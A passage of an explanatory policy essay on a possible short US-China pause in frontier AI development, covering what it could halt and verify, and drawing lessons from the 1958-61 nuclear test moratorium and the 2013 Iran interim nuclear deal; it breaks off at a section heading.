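# A short first US-China pause on frontier AI development: what it could contain, what it could find out and what could be checked

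## What a first pause would be and why it might come before a treaty

A first-phase pause is a halt to frontier AI development for a fixed number of months that the United States and China would agree to before negotiating any comprehensive treaty. Frontier development means the training and research that produce models more capable than any existing one. A comprehensive treaty would set permanent limits, create an inspection body, and include rules for joining, enforcement and exit. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to neither.

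People have argued about short halts since at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate that followed, classified the request as a "Simple Pause". The companies kept training. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter with a softer request, titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reprinted their reasoning that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure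 not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

The essay *The Scramble* sketches how a short first deal might come about. A US president becomes alarmed about AI far smarter than people, and two to four weeks of emergency bargaining produce an interim deal that gives negotiators about three months to work out a durable one. The interim deal would take effect only once AI systems were close to recursive self-improvement, the point at which they could improve themselves with little human help.

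### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers ("weights") that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the network produces useful output. This takes computing power, or compute, from specialized chips in data centers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a main training run, or pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The size of a run is usually given as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

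In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. Post-training needs less compute than the main run but more labor. According to the same report, since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making them bigger. Once the finished model is in service, each use of it (inference) also takes some compute.

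Most of the research lies outside this sequence. Companies run small-scale experiments, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research and development compute with the part spent on the final runs behind their released models. The final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI and, at two Chinese companies, 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The error bars are wide, and the figures are in dollars rather than operations, but the final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

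AI systems now do part of this research themselves. The July signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". How much this speeds up the research is disputed. Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation group METR, examined figures Anthropic had published on its coding in the second quarter of 2026 and argued that faster coding does not speed up research proportionally. If half of a researcher's work is not coding and cannot be sped up, then free and instant code at most doubles the researcher's output. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

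### What a pause could stop and what it could leave running

The main training run is the obvious thing to stop because it is large and long, needs a great many chips working together, and could be defined by two governments according to its training compute. But a pause that stopped only this would still let developers post-train their existing models and run all the experiments that make the next main run better. On Denain and Wu's figures, most of the money goes to those experiments and other research.

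A pause on post-training is harder to define. Few people would want it to stop a hospital from training an existing model further on X-ray images, though that is post-training. Post-training is also harder to distinguish from serving customers. Denain and Wu point out that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce answers before they can be scored. From outside the building, a cluster doing this may look much like one answering customers. Automated AI research is even harder to distinguish, because when a company has an existing model work on its successor, the chips are running that model just as they would for customers.

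AI companies could keep serving customers under nearly any version of a pause, which would limit its cost because they would keep the revenue from that service. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, the computing that serves customers. A frontier pause would also not affect most of the world's AI chips, because frontier labs don't use them (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Safety research could continue too if the parties found a way to limit the capability gains that come with it. *The Scramble* lists how to do that among its unanswered questions.

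Another of those questions is whether companies could keep installing chips, since a pause on training and a pause on building data centers are different agreements. If they did, they would end the pause with more computing capacity than they had at the start. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, capacity would grow to about 1.7 times its initial level during a six-month pause, and larger, faster training might make up some of the delay in the first weeks afterward. It is unclear whether this "overhang" is a serious danger or would only modestly reduce the time gained.

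### What each side can see

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Verification is meant to supply that confidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification usually starts with a declaration, a party's formal statement of its chips, data centers and training runs. The other party then looks for evidence that the declaration is false or incomplete.

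A state can collect some of that evidence alone, using satellite images, intercepted signals and other methods that arms control negotiators call national technical means. Satellites can help find large data centers, which are big buildings that draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. To learn what the chips inside are computing, the inspecting state needs the other side's cooperation. The simplest form is on-site inspection, in which the state's own staff or an international body's staff visit to check the declaration. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, makes the same division between unilateral and bilateral methods.

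Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could almost immediately start on the simplest work, visiting known data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the more sophisticated methods in their survey need years of research first. Two years later, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from both countries and elsewhere, describe verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and warn that the mechanisms still vary in maturity. A pause that began soon would therefore rest mainly on old methods. *The Scramble* accepts this and proposes to rely on spies, satellites and inspectors.

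### The case for starting small

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to bring into force, and AI capabilities change a good deal in five years. A short agreement could be quicker because it has fewer terms to settle. If it includes an expiry clause, which ends the agreement on a set date unless both parties renew it, negotiators can leave aside permanent limits, the voting rules of an inspection body and how to treat countries that refuse to join.

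A short pause also requires less verification. If only a few data centers could carry out a forbidden training run, inspectors can concentrate on those, and they need to monitor them for months rather than decades. If one party complies while the other cheats, the compliant party loses some months of progress. That loss may matter, but it is smaller than the loss from years of one-sided compliance.

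The main argument for a first-phase pause, as distinct from a merely modest treaty, is that it would produce information. Nobody has ever inspected a rival's AI data centers under an agreement. Doing it once, even badly, would show which declarations inspectors can check, where disputes arise and how much secrecy each side insists on. It would also bring more people into verification work. *The Scramble* estimates that fewer than 100 full-time staff now work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and predicts a hundredfold or thousandfold increase once a government commits itself. That prediction is a generous guess, but some growth seems likely.

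Some people who favor small steps would not begin with a pause. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would start with shared technical work on narrowly defined risks, and leave red lines and restrictions on releases until gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise recommends an emergency channel and a working group first. On this view, a pause is already a large step. The disagreement is over whether the two rivals need trust before they accept restraint, or can build it through a short, checked period of restraint.

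### The case against

A pause may run out before anyone has learned much. *We're Not Ready*, an earlier post on pausing, argues that adequate protection would need information security that could take years to build and scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict, so that "even decades might or might not be enough". If the purpose of a pause is to make advanced AI safe, six months is far too short. Supporters of a first phase want only to find out what a treaty would need, which is a more realistic goal for that time. They still have to show that a few months would be enough, since arranging access for inspectors would take up part of them.

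The older worry is cheating. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, describes two ways in which arms agreements fail. A party may leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners are still bound. The institute's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship tonnage of five powers. Or a party may stay in and secretly carry on while appearing to comply. Open exit does limited damage to a pause that would end within months anyway. Secret defection is more serious because it gives the cheating side an advantage over the side that stopped, and a short pause has the weakest verification and gives inspectors the least time to catch anything.

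A weak agreement might also use up the political will for a stronger one. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that US-Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that two agreements followed within nine months. If serious limits depend on a shock of that kind and governments respond to one with a six-month pause, the alarm may have faded by the time the pause ends. But the two agreements were a hotline and a partial test ban that left underground explosions legal, so the same history could also suggest that small agreements come first even after a major shock.

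### Five choices in every design

For any pause, the two governments have to agree on what stops. A narrow rule, such as a ban on main training runs above a given size, is easy to check but also easy to get around. A broader rule that covers post-training and automated research would slow progress more, but inspectors would have to see much more of what companies do.

Then there is the length. A longer pause leaves more time to learn, and also more time for a hidden project to get somewhere.

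Someone has to check compliance. It could be the two governments through their own intelligence, inspectors each country sends to the other, an international body, or the companies themselves. *The Scramble* proposes that the American companies sign a charter, verify one another's compliance and report to Washington.

Each side also has to gain something from a pause. The United States is ahead, so to Americans a pause looks like giving China time to catch up. To the Chinese it can look like being frozen in second place, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal on the pace of development that makes that position permanent. An expiry clause removes that objection, but it doesn't by itself give China a reason to stop now.

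How the pause ends may be the hardest part to draft. The agreement could lapse on a fixed date, continue if both parties consent, or give way to a further stage once they have met some condition. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reprinted questions about the third option from Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI who later signed the July letter. He asked advocates what the condition would be, who would decide whether the parties had met it, and what would happen if the parties disagreed about that. A fixed date avoids these questions, but it ends the pause whether or not anyone is ready.

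### Why two countries would be enough to begin

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database, which Poleg charts by country in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. The database covers only selected models, but those are the ones a pause would concern. There are also few enough frontier organizations that governments can summon their leaders by name. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, counts perhaps two dozen across both countries, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade restrictions had to reach.

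Each government also cites the other as its reason for not pausing. The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An agreement between the two would remove that reason, though others might remain.

During the pause, developers in third countries could still improve open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. Copying a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, would help those developers catch up, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it cannot directly take them past the best existing model. Going further would take compute on a scale that few outside the two countries have. Ball asked whether Washington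 would have to stop investors from funding laboratories and data centers abroad, and revoke the passports of researchers who might join them. Those are fair questions about a treaty lasting years, but in a few months not much money or talent could move and start producing frontier models.

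## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them for almost three years. They had no treaty, no inspectors and no agreed way to verify that testing had stopped. They planned to work out verification during the moratorium, which makes it a close precedent for a first-phase pause on AI.

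Fallout was the main reason for stopping the tests. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test (equal to 15 million tons of TNT) contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Both superpowers came to accept that they should at least discuss a ban, but they disagreed about what should come first. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that Moscow initially wanted testing to stop before anyone built a monitoring system, because inspections without a treaty would help American spies. Washington wanted monitoring in place first, because a closed society could test in secret.

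On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a very large series of tests and the Americans were about to start one, so President Eisenhower called the offer a "gimmick". He proposed a meeting of technical experts instead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed to the meeting in May.

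### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. The West sent a single delegation from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent one each. Three physicists represented the United States, with about a dozen scientific advisers and three junior State Department observers. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether one was feasible.

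Tests in the air and the oceans were fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. An explosion deep underground could be detected only from its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so every distant station should record an initial upward movement, while an earthquake should produce an initial downward movement at some of them. The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada in September 1957.

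The number of control posts needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. Sir William Penney, who headed the British group, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal. Each post would need about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union.

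That still left an estimated 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the site of each one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) reported that a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time for fresh tunnels and mine shafts, and might drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. The conference did not settle who would order a visit. The West wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto.

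Even so, the seven weeks changed some minds. According to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an inside account by the CIA official Herbert Scoville, many American delegates arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a system it could cheat. But the Soviet experts pressed for a more sensitive network than the West did, and they accepted sampling flights over their own territory with foreign observers aboard. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union would sooner abandon a moratorium openly than risk being caught testing in secret, which was a good prediction. Edward Teller, the best-known American opponent of a ban, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion.

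Before either government decides on a pause, American and Chinese engineers could hold similar talks about what inspectors could detect in a data center. They would need to be clearer than the two sides were in 1958 about whether their findings committed either government to an agreement.

### Stopping without a treaty

On August 22, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) offered to suspend US testing for one year from the opening of treaty negotiations on October 31, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under the treaty, the United States would renew the suspension each year if the inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then tested heavily in the two months before the deadline. AI companies with advance notice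 of a pause would have a similar incentive to rush their training runs.

The moratorium nearly failed in its first week. On November 7, Eisenhower announced that the Soviet Union had continued testing after the talks opened (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). He said this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that the country would not resume its tests "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped.

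Eisenhower later extended the suspension to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he called the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet Union had said it would not test as long as the West did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing for the next 20 months, although no formal commitment to a moratorium remained. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

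### Worse data and the "big hole"

The Americans had fired several underground shots in the Hardtack II series in October 1958, just before the deadline. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first motion was harder to read. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from December 30, 1958, reports that a group of seismologists found the experts' conclusions about five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". A weaker signal makes an explosion of a given yield resemble a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are far more common. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 events a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, compared with the conference's estimate of 20 to 100.

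Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation also had a new theory of how a country could cheat on a test ban. He calculated that if a bomb went off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, which could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the idea in Geneva in late 1959, Bethe recalled, "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it.

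The Soviets had also refused to consider the Hardtack data on the weak grounds that the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified. They had better objections. Only two of the eight underground explosions had given usable records, and fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded them were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner admitted that the sample was small. In the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), the panel suggested ways to recover the lost capability, such as putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten and adding unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart. Both changes would have put more equipment on Soviet territory.

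Much of the pessimism turned out to be wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of his ambiguous events would be in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the figure was known to be approximately zero. Seismologists had learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing different kinds of seismic wave, since explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size. The cavity was also harder to build than the theory suggested. An American project to dig one for a shot of just 100 tons had overspent its $3.2 million budget by 1965 without starting construction.

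These improvements took money and time. The Berkner panel got US funding for seismology raised many times over from its pre-1960 level of about $0.7 million a year. The greatest gains came after 1963, when seismologists had a steady supply of underground tests to study. The early research mostly produced bad news for supporters of a ban, which opponents could use immediately. The same could happen in the first months of an AI pause if inspectors found ways to cheat faster than ways to detect cheating.

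### The haggling over inspections

There were now too many ambiguous events for inspecting all of them to be realistic. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March, provided that smaller tests also stopped while the two sides did joint research. Eisenhower agreed to that in principle. The two sides still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium on smaller tests at a summit in Paris. In early May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

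Neither side fully understood that the same magnitude threshold would allow different yields in the two countries. American experts had converted magnitude (m) to yield in kilotons (Y) with a formula based on Nevada, m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which puts magnitude 4.75 at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock is different, so the limit would have let the Americans test bombs four times as large as the Soviets could. Limiting training compute as a proxy for capability has a similar weakness, because one company may get more capability than another from the same number of operations.

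By 1961 the Americans were asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a chapter of an arms control history, says they also disagreed about who would run the verification system. The Americans proposed a single neutral administrator, and the Soviets proposed a council of three that could act only unanimously.

### The Soviet resumption

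According to The National Interest's *Russia's 57-Megaton Tsar Bomb*, Khrushchev told his leading weapons scientists on July 10, 1961, to resume testing. Negotiations continued in Geneva, where the American ambassador was still offering new terms on August 28. Two days later the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it carried out the first test on September 1. It conducted more than 40 tests in about two months, including one of 58 megatons, the largest explosion anyone had ever set off.

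American intelligence saw several motives for the Soviet decision to resume testing. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) lists the technical ones, of which work on missile defenses was probably the most urgent. The CIA (1961) added that the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. The Soviet government blamed NATO and the French tests.

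The Soviets could restart quickly because the moratorium covered only explosions. Their laboratories had continued designing weapons, and a panel under Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research for the new series dated from the moratorium. This broke no promise, and Eisenhower had said publicly that American weapons research would continue too. But the American laboratories had not prepared to test. They were not even allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like a plan to resume testing. The United States managed a small underground test on September 15, 1961, but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets resumed.

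In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy argued that this delay was unavoidable because top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay on alert "waiting for some other nation to break an agreement". Keeping scientists and laboratories ready may be harder for an open society than for a closed one.

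Kennedy said that the Soviet Union "callously broke its moratorium", but the National Academies chapter points out that no moratorium was formally in effect. Both positions are defensible, because the three governments had never agreed on how long the pause would last, what notice they owed each other or whether a French test counted. The 2013 interim agreement with Iran, by contrast, had a six-month term. A fixed term would not have stopped Khrushchev, but an agreed notice period would at least have made a surprise resumption a clear violation. Kennedy vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium". He did postpone underground tests during talks in January 1963, but said in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that the United States was keeping its capability to resume at any time.

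### What the 1963 treaty covered

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty followed an approach that the US Atomic Energy Commission had proposed in December 1958. The Commission wanted to ban atmospheric tests first, because they caused most of the fallout and states could already detect them, and leave underground tests for later. Eisenhower offered something similar in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it.

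After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev tried again to agree on a complete test ban. Kennedy lowered his demand to seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban. Negotiations opened in Moscow on July 15 and took only ten days.

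The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permitted underground tests as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The treaty had no inspectors or control posts, because each side could monitor compliance with its own national technical means.

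The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made vigorous underground testing one of their conditions for supporting the treaty. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty even furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine. Serious negotiations on a comprehensive ban did not resume until 1994, and the resulting 1996 treaty is still not in force.

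An AI agreement that banned only the largest training runs, because they are the easiest to check, could likewise push companies toward post-training and smaller experiments.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear test is a sudden event that other countries can detect from far away. In December 1961 stations in Japan and Sweden picked up a three-kiloton explosion under New Mexico. A training run gives off no such signal, and from outside it can look much like running a finished model for customers. In 1963 both sides wanted to stop a large class of tests that each could monitor from its own territory, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for AI.

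The experts of 1958 could also quantify their uncertainty, estimating that 170 posts would identify 90% of events above five kilotons. That estimate soon looked wrong by a factor of four, but officials could see what the change meant and what a fix would require. AI negotiators would need similar estimates of the chance that a given inspection team would catch a forbidden training run of a given size. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that any agreement limiting China's AI would be "impossible to verify". Shih and colleagues are more hopeful, but they expect practical arrangements to require more research and testing, as well as the involvement of governments and industry.

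Inspectors' access is likely to be more sensitive too. The Soviets called inspections espionage, even though an inspector visiting the site of a suspected earthquake would have learned little about how to build a bomb. An inspector inside an AI data center would be much closer to the technology itself. China also has no history with this kind of bargain. It refused to sign the 1963 treaty and tested its first bomb in 1964, and some of its strategists regard arms control as a way for strong powers to stay ahead.

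AI training could probably restart faster than nuclear testing did. A nuclear test took months of work at a remote site, whereas a company that had used its chips to serve customers during a pause could switch them back to training much sooner. The delay that hurt the Americans in 1961 would be shorter, but the other side would also have less warning of a restart.

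## The six-month interim agreement with Iran of 2013

The Joint Plan of Action was a short written agreement that froze most of Iran's nuclear program for six months while diplomats negotiated a permanent deal. Iran concluded it in Geneva on November 24, 2013, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It is the closest case to a first-phase pause on AI. Unlike the test moratorium of 1958, it had a fixed term, written limits and inspectors on site. It also led, as intended, to a larger agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, which the United States left less than three years later.

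The dispute was about enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to between 3% and 5% for power reactors, or to about 90% for a bomb. Most of the work goes into reaching 20%. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. The centrifuges have to remove about 965 of the other atoms to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the total effort of producing uranium for a bomb. In 2013 Iran had nearly enough 20% uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment.

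### What Iran stopped and what it kept doing

In the four-page *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 5% and to make no "further advances" at its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow or at its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for a bomb. It would install no more centrifuges and would leave idle the ones it had installed but not yet started. According to the White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program*, those were about half the machines at Natanz and three-quarters at Fordow. Iran could build new centrifuges only to replace broken ones, so it could not use the six months to stockpile machines to switch on afterward. An AI pause that let companies keep buying chips would not prevent similar stockpiling.

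The agreement did more than freeze Iran's stock of its most sensitive material, 209.1 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%. Iran had to dilute half of it to no more than 5% and convert the rest to an oxide, a solid that centrifuges cannot process, for use as fuel in a research reactor in Tehran. It also promised not to build a line for turning the oxide back into gas.

Iran could keep enriching uranium up to 5%, and could continue its existing research on better centrifuges as long as it did not accumulate the uranium enriched in that research.

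### Daily inspections and money in instalments

Before the interim agreement, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been visiting Natanz and Fordow every few weeks. Under the agreement they could go every day and review the surveillance footage, so they would notice a violation sooner. They visited Arak at least monthly instead of about once every three months. Iran also gave them access to its centrifuge workshops and its uranium mines and mills. A commission of experts from all the parties was to meet at least once a month to deal with problems.

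In return, the six powers offered sanctions relief worth $6 billion to $7 billion. The largest part was $4.2 billion of Iran's own oil revenue, which sanctions had kept abroad. The White House expected Iran to gain about $1.5 billion more from the suspension of sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry. The main oil, banking and financial sanctions stayed in force. Iran still could not use most of its $100 billion in foreign reserves, and the White House calculated that oil sanctions would cost the country about $30 billion over the same six months.

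The White House called this relief "limited, temporary, targeted, and reversible". According to the US summary reprinted in the Iran Primer's *White House* (2014), Iran would receive the $4.2 billion in eight instalments between February 1 and July 20, 2014, each conditional on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments. Two of the payments also depended on how much of the 20% uranium Iran had diluted, and the last instalment would come only on the final day. The six powers could not take back payments already made, so they relied on those still to come to keep Iran compliant. If Iran had broken the agreement at the end of March, it would have lost $2.65 billion, as well as the suspension of sanctions.

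The United States could release licenses for chip exports to China in the same way, month by month, as inspectors confirmed compliance. Delivered chips would be as hard to get back as the instalments released to Iran, and they keep their value after a pause ends. Access to chips that stay in American data centers would be easier to cut off.

### How six months became two years

The freeze took effect on January 20, 2014, eight weeks after the parties agreed on it in Geneva. They needed until January 12 to settle how to carry out the four-page agreement. In Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan*, a US official explained that the two sides first needed a broad range of technical understandings because so much had to happen on the first day. They managed this with an experienced inspectorate already in Iran, and American and Chinese negotiators would probably need longer.

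The parties had hoped to finish a comprehensive agreement and begin carrying it out within a year. In July 2014 they extended the freeze to November 24, and on that day they extended it again to June 30, 2015. When the final round of talks overran, the U.S. Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance on the Continuation of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2015) announced a further seven days, and the departments later announced two more extensions of three days each. The parties reached the comprehensive agreement on July 14, but they kept the interim relief going until Iran had carried out its first obligations under the new agreement in January 2016, so the six-month agreement lasted two years.

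Each long extension gave Iran access to more money. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings* (2014), the US government's account of the first, says that Iran got access to another $2.8 billion over four months. In exchange, Iran agreed to make 25 kilograms of its 20% enriched uranium oxide into reactor fuel and to convert about three tons of very low-enriched uranium back to the natural level. PBS's *Talks to continue on limiting Iran's nuclear program* (2014) reported that Iran received $700 million a month during the second extension. The monthly rate never changed, so the parties did not have to renegotiate it each time.

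### Breakout time

American officials judged both agreements largely by their effect on breakout time. In general this is how long a party that abandons or secretly breaks the limits would need to reach a decisive capability. For Iran it meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which analysts usually take to be 25 kilograms. The calculation is roughly

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work the centrifuges can do per month.

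A stockpile of partly enriched uranium reduces the enrichment work left to make a bomb's worth, and more or better centrifuges do that work faster. *Negotiations On Iran's Nuclear Program* (Albright, 2014) gave the US Senate a worked example for a comprehensive agreement. Albright estimated that a limit of about 4,000 first-generation centrifuges, which could do 3,600 units of enrichment work a year, would leave Iran six months from a bomb's worth of uranium. If a newer model did four units a year per machine, the limit would have to fall to 900 machines to keep the same six months.

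Albright, of the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Iran's minimum breakout time was 1 to 1.6 months before the freeze and would rise to between 1.9 and 2.2 months under the interim terms. That is a small gain for $7 billion, but he thought it significant because inspectors who came every day would notice a breakout almost at once. Without the agreement, Iran would also have kept adding centrifuges and 20% uranium, and Albright expected that by mid-2014 it would be able to produce enough material for a bomb before anyone detected it.

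The 2015 agreement did much more than the interim one. *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Katzman and Kerr, 2015) describes limits meant to keep Iran's nuclear program peaceful in exchange for a broad suspension of US, EU and UN sanctions. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, down from more than 10,000. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The Obama administration estimated that these limits together raised breakout time to about 12 months for the first decade.

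Breakout time is an incomplete measure even for uranium. The Arms Control Association points out that it leaves out the work of turning the uranium into a weapon, which former US officials thought might take another year. It also measures only a country's capability, which may have little to do with its leaders' intentions.

### What the inspectors found

The IAEA reported on Iran's compliance about once a month. Its *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), which covers the 17 months to the end of June 2015, confirmed that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5% at any declared facility, had made no further advances at Natanz, Fordow or Arak, and had given inspectors daily access. World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* reported that Iran had eliminated all 209.1 kilograms of its uranium gas enriched to 20% by the July 2014 deadline.

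Iran's record on low-enriched uranium was less tidy. Iran was supposed to convert any new 5% material it made into oxide so that its stockpile of gas would not grow, but it finished the conversion plant about five months late. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* reports that the stockpile grew from about 7,600 kilograms in January 2014 to 8,475 in May, partly because Iran diluted its 20% uranium, as it was required to do. The Washington Institute called this kind of slow growth a "creep-out" strategy. By June 30, 2015, the stockpile was down to 7,537 kilograms. Iran had not clearly broken a rule by letting the stockpile grow, because the cap applied only to the amount it held at the end of the six months. A cap on computing power in an AI agreement would need to apply every day.

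Albright found a more serious gap in the research exemption. Iran was running 164 of its advanced centrifuges at a pilot plant and then mixing the enriched uranium back with the waste, so it accumulated none. This complied with the agreement, but Iran's engineers could measure the enrichment level before remixing, and the inspectors could not see those measurements. Albright expected Iran to come out of the freeze much better prepared to mass-produce the new machines. AI companies that stopped large training runs but continued their small experiments would be in a similar position.

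The IAEA could confirm only what happened at places its inspectors could enter. In early 2014 Iran was still keeping them out of part of the Parchin military complex, where they suspected past work on bomb components. Iran had rebuilt the site after they asked to see it.

### The quarrel over leverage and enrichment

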